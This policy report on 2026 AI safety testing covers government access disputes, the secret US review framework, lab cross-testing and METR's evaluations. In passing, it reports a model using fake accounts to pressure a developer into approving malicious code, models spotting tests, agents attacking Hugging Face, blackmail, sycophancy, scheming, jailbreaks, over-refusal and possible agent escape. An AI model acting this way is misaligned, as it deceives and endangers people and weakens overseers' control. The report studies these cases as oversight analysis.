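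In another UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised more often that they were being tested. Apollo Research had the same doubt about its own results for Astra.

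The incident also shows that a safety test can affect people who never agreed to take part. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that evaluators still have no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts in the real world. Older methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

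UK AISI's voluntary agreements with the major developers give it access to models before release. Microsoft announced one in May 2026 alongside its agreement with CAISI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said the company's work with the government testers would include assessing safeguards and helping to reduce national security and large-scale public safety risks (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*).

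Four months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it, which showed that such agreements do not guarantee access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. UK AISI later wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access.

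British officials feared losing access to other advanced models, and some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, notes that nobody had confirmed this suspicion. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision, but had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

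On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy allowed British tests after the American ones or it was applied less consistently than the official suggested.

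The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before release.

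Narayan, the minister, cautioned in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed" about whether any arrangement is permanent. UK AISI's access depends on the goodwill of both the developers and their home government. A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in the UK, but it could not override an American export restriction.

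### CAISI's budget, leadership and legal standing

CAISI has the opposite problem, because it is close to the leading developers but has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that Britain, however, has no major AI developers of its own. CAISI has also lost staff, while each new agreement brings it more models to test. The AI agents that companies now release also take longer to test than chatbots that only answer questions.

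The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director and lost the job four days later. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the post. If a director can be forced out over ties to a company the centre evaluates, outsiders may doubt that the centre will treat that company neutrally.

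The next director, Chris Fall, said in May that the new agreements would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment". *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became CAISI's acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

The White House has also taken closer control of CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. By then the administration had renamed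 CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from scientific advisers. CAISI has stopped publishing reports, so outsiders cannot check whether political pressure has affected its findings.

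No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it, move its staff or change its priorities without asking Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill was part of a larger package, and nothing in that package had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

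In late November Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the legislation before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports a proposed budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre receives now.

At least one of the companies under evaluation, OpenAI, supports a stronger CAISI. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models because no state can fully match its expertise and resources. OpenAI also wants a single national safety regime, so its support for CAISI is partly an argument about who should regulate the company.

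OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted testing by independent evaluation firms, whose access to their models the companies can limit or end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that a government can use classified information and share its findings across agencies in ways that a private evaluator cannot. Permanent legal status and more money would help CAISI do that work, but they alone would not require any company to provide a model for testing.

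## The 2026 US framework for testing models before release

No federal law requires developers to give the US government their models to test. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting them to do so. Ten days later his administration used its existing export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two newly launched models. Developers deciding whether to accept the invitation therefore have to consider what other powers the government could use against them.

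### The executive order of 2 June

The order followed months of alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, helped lead the government's response in the spring after Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the government to give security more weight when evaluating models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

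Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the reversal to concerns that Sacks reportedly raised. The final order allows for up to 30 days of early government access, down from 90 in the draft.

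White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
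3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait much longer. Coverage depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

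One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what agencies can do under the order. Another provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a consulting role. Some officials complained that a new group would do CAISI's existing work. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also from the Journal, reports that Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order.

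### The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for general use, with extra safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

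Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The government never published the letter. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* says officials were concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 give information about security flaws in websites.

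Critics doubted that this justified a worldwide ban. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the jailbreak as potential and narrow, and cites Katie Moussouris, the head of a cybersecurity firm, who said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Even if they were, the model could still have been too dangerous to release.

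Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could therefore act on its own judgement, without the classified benchmark the order had just commissioned.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, although it no longer needed an export licence.

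The extra safeguards are the best evidence for the government's side. If they closed a dangerous gap, the shutdown made the public safer. But the government published neither the letter nor any test results from before and after the repair, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. It had received a request rather than an order, though RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default", but considered cooperation the best route to wider access. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

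The administration had presented its policy as a way to get the benefits of advanced models while protecting the country's networks. A limited release can serve that purpose, because banks and utilities can use a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals get access to the model. OpenAI objected to making government selection of its customers permanent. It also had to decide two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so it is hard to treat its consent as entirely free.

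### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, and an unnamed White House official announced its completion on 3 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

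The next day, officials told a handful of technology companies at a briefing that the framework would stay private and that they would hold a public event to promote it. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

Little is known about the cybersecurity tests beyond what the order says. The NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, and it may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government has not disclosed what tasks a model must attempt, what score makes it a covered model, or whether the testers receive a version without safeguards. It also has not explained what happens if a model crosses the threshold and its developer wants to release it anyway.

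Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September. Sam Altman disclosed that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", without revealing what the reviewers found.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Within two weeks the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

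Later that month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the documents it most wanted. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld material:

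- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cited confidential business information, private legal advice and a 2015 law that protects the sharing of cyber threat information. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, so the government's argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either the official was mistaken, or the government classified at least part of the framework later.

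The messages about trusted partners listed in the index begin on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was clearing customers before it had finished the rules. It said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, which suggests that companies proposed their own customers and officials decided which could have early access. The messages continue until 17 September, so the vetting did not end with GPT-5.6.

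By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross, who had implemented the order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. A change of director matters more when the rules are secret, because a company that believes the new office is treating it differently has no public text to cite.

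### Licensing in practice or a free choice

In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last was already a practical problem for UK AISI, which had temporarily lost access to new American models in September.

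The argument for calling this licensing is based on how companies are likely to behave. A developer preparing a launch knows that the Commerce Department can block foreign access at short notice and that complying may mean shutting the model down for everyone. Submitting the model early is the easiest way to find out whether officials object. If they do, the developer has good reason to delay, add safeguards or limit the release, even though the order does not require any of these. The developer then acts much like a licence applicant, but without the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

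This criticism comes from opposite political directions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology, argues that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed its author's earlier warning about involuntary pre-approval.

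The opposing view is based on the order's wording. BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable starting point and stresses that the order imposes no new mandatory regulation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the clause disclaiming any licence is the most important in the order, because it rules out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. The centre also sees the government benchmark as a possible basis for a future mandatory system.

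The courts also offer companies some protection. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without a statute, and that judges would quickly block any attempt. Export law may not provide that authority. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that export law fits AI models poorly, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to information that does not yet exist is not a release. The administration had also rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. A company that challenged a letter like the one of 12 June might well win.

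A company that went to court would have to survive until the judgment, and it could win after its model had become obsolete, because developers replace their best models every few months. Anthropic complied and worked with the government to restore access.

Anthropic had been under a testing agreement with the government since 2024, but this cooperation did not protect it in June. The letter it received followed a reported jailbreak, not a refusal to cooperate, and the framework did not exist yet. The June events therefore do not show that the government punishes companies for declining a review.

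"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of June 2026, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers and OpenAI released a model only to vetted customers. The evidence about the framework since August is weaker, because outsiders do not know whether any company has declined a review or what happened to it afterwards. If a leading developer openly released a covered model without a review and suffered no retaliation, that would be strong evidence that reviews are voluntary in practice.

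### How secrecy weakens outside checks

A company can now tell customers that the government has reviewed its model, but customers can't find out whether the testers saw the final version, found a serious flaw, or had their advice ignored. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims.

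The secrecy also makes other evaluators' work harder. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, released their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Other developers could use both publications to look for similar weaknesses. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this problem cannot know whether the federal review tests for it, so they may duplicate the government's work or recommend measures that conflict with its requirements.

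Outsiders have just as little chance of checking the government's decisions. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a security firm or a bank, and those excluded cannot learn why officials chose a competitor. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the decision. Even if the government had sound reasons, secrecy prevents it from proving that.

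Some secrecy is justified because publishing the benchmark's tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant who accepts the case for reviews before release, points to export controls as a precedent in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The government has long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger those controls, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know when to expect a review.

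Cyber ability is harder to express as one number than the length of an encryption key, and a developer might aim to score just below a published threshold. These objections to publishing the threshold do not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish the framework's legal basis, the steps of the review, the number of models reviewed and the time each review took without revealing any test questions. The order protects the confidentiality of the models that developers hand over, but it designates only the benchmarking process as classified.

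## Rival labs and outside evaluators testing models by private agreement

AI companies can also invite rivals or private evaluators to test their models without involving a government. These arrangements have produced some of the most detailed public evidence about frontier models. But the company being tested chooses its testers and sets the terms of access.

### The cross-tests of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

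The testers used the public API, through which software developers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models because they would have interfered with testing. The results therefore describe the models themselves and may not match what users of ChatGPT or the Claude app experienced. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that required it.

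OpenAI's tests fell into four families:

- *Instruction hierarchy* tests check whether a model puts a developer's instructions above a user's, for example by keeping a password secret.
- *Jailbreaking* tests disguise forbidden requests. One used 60 questions, each in about 20 versions.
- *Hallucination* tests ask factual questions and count the invented answers. The models could not search the web.
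- *Scheming* tests place a model in one of 13 simulated jobs that tempt it to break a promise, sabotage its work or lie about what it has done. OpenAI designed them with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times.

Anthropic concentrated on behaviour in long conversations. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,250 simulated exchanges, and Claude Opus 4 scored the exchanges for problems such as helping with crimes or flattering the user. Other tests measured whether a model would blackmail someone in a fictional company, or carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

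### What the companies found in each other's models

The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions. In music, one of their worst subjects, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right, or about five correct answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right, or about 19 correct and 19 wrong. OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more correct answers overall but also many more wrong ones.

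OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty, but its figures support this only weakly. If that were so, the Claude models should have been right more often than o3 when they did answer, unless they were less accurate to begin with. The ratio of correct to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

Anthropic's most worrying results were that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, under developer instructions that encouraged compliance, often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials. In most cases a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and often required an elaborate pretext. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and in extreme cases models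 encouraged people who appeared delusional. In the blackmail scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenario for these two models, so their rates cannot be compared with those of the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic each found the other's models overcautious. OpenAI thought Claude's refusals made it less useful, while Anthropic found that o3 refused harmless requests more often than any other model, in about 4% of conversations compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI asked for obscure facts and Anthropic set tasks that looked risky, such as routine security work.

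OpenAI and Anthropic also differed on what the results showed about reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI took o3's good results in Anthropic's tests as outside confirmation that reasoning improves safety. But in OpenAI's own scheming tests, reasoning models showed no consistent advantage. Bowman and colleagues were inconsistent about o4-mini, OpenAI's other reasoning model. In their summary, they rate it and o3 as at least as well behaved as Claude overall, but in their detailed findings they group it with the weaker models on misuse.

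### What cross-testing added and what it missed

OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models were robust, so part of the exercise only confirmed what it knew. The clearest gain over self-testing was that the exercise exposed faults in the test methods that a company testing only its own models could easily miss. OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's models, often marking a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap in one jailbreaking test came from the grader. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the software's tools in about 6% of conversations.

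The exercise also made unflattering findings about GPT-4o public while the model was still widely used. A rival has less reason than the developer to play down such results, though it may have reason to exaggerate them. The two companies exchanged findings before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

Neither company claimed that the results ranked the models fairly. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller models, and both companies warned that artificial scenarios reveal little about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The tests also could not have prevented a dangerous launch, because all six models were already on the market. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.

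OpenAI called the exercise a valuable path for the industry and wanted more standardised testing tools. Anthropic expected close coordination with rivals to remain a small part of its safety work because it takes a lot of organising. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them.

### Reports of a standing agreement in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed formalizing such tests. The agreement would have been legally binding, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, published by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models,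 so like the 2025 exercise it would have found problems only after launch.

Accounts of the status of the talks conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes them as still under way. The Taiwanese report, citing one informed person, places them earlier in the year and says it was unclear whether they had produced a deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast that summarized the reporting and said the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan was writing for investors and relying on a second-hand account, so this is weak evidence that the talks collapsed, but none of these reports describes a signed agreement.

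Elon Musk made a more ambitious proposal at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. He suggested that labs test one another's models before release, so that a rival could raise an alarm while there was still time to act. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Musk argued that if a company released a model after such a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". The warning would be written evidence that the company had known of the danger.

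That liability would give the tests force without a regulator, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against them. By taking part, a company risks creating evidence against itself that it could avoid by staying out. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to work unless every company has to do it. Testing access would also make it easier for a rival to copy a model by distillation, which may be why the proposed deal barred each company from keeping the other's data.

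There is no public sign that labs have adopted Musk's plan. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that the three companies were working together on safety, but such cooperation need not include access to unreleased models.

### Who pays evaluators and who controls their reports

An outside evaluator does not compete with the developer, so it can more easily gain access to confidential material, but it may still depend on the developer. Commercial red-teaming firms, such as the four that searched GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, have a conflict of interest if the company they are testing is also their customer. METR, the nonprofit that has done much of the work described below, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid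 slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give METR model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing this support.

METR's access has grown. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other non-public material for its first review of an Anthropic risk report (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second (METR, 2026). In May, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research (METR, 2026). Reviewers with confidential drafts could therefore press for changes as well as comment on the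 finished report.

In a broader pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR asked whether such agents might escape the company's control, which is a danger even if the company never releases the model. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual test of one model at launch.

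Companies often keep some control over what evaluators publish, with good reason, since a report might reveal a security weakness or a trade secret. But they could also use that control to remove an embarrassing finding, so METR states in its reports whether the company cut anything that mattered to its conclusions. In the four-company pilot, METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text.

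### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. One section argued that, as of July, there was a low risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 20 October METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

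The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it altogether. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. None of the changes altered a conclusion. Reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously even if it is never used, but METR still published some severe criticism.

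Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the reassurance much less durable, because good training might keep a model safe as it improves, but a model that is safe because it lacks ability becomes more dangerous with each upgrade. The models covered by the review were already three months old when it appeared.

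The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

The public version of Anthropic's risk report left out some examples that the reviewers saw. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public this, but readers had to trust it on the details.

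On 5 November METR published two more documents, after getting much deeper access than before. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

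In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic used its redaction rights this time. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Comparing the October and November reports suggests a trade-off between how much an evaluator learns and how much it can publish. METR could publish everything it wrote when it had access to one document, but when it had access to the company's research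 data, it learned far more and could show much less of it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could see how models behave inside a company and how the company responds to problems. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began a month later, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) emphasises in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

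This is a large improvement on the terms of the October review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement. An evaluator inside the company can look for evidence that nobody thought to include in a report and see whether managers act on a warning. But a company without a veto may still be able to remove confidential details, and November's assessment showed how much can be removed on those grounds.

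Some security professionals doubted that six people would be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and long-established procedures. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both views are reasonable, because six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but if they raised no warning, it would not mean they had examined everything.

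Others question METR's independence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an openly partisan article, points out that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague. It also cites links between METR's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and is influential at Anthropic. The article offers no evidence that these ties changed a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which counts against the charge. Still, AI safety is a small field where many people know one another, and evaluators with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things. Using several evaluators with different funders and outlooks would reduce that risk.

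OpenAI has also given METR access to some of its systems, including records of the Hugging Face attack. On 22 October METR announced that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But by then OpenAI was in a public dispute about how its employees had dealt with METR.

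### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, first reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

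The researchers deny wrongdoing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR but offering no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Balesni reported being faulted for speaking too much to outside safety groups, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

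OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told the Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company insists in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but does not give more detail about what the researchers did.

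Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI has not published its findings, perhaps for legitimate legal reasons, and the researchers cannot prove that they shared nothing improper. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in employees who criticized it less.

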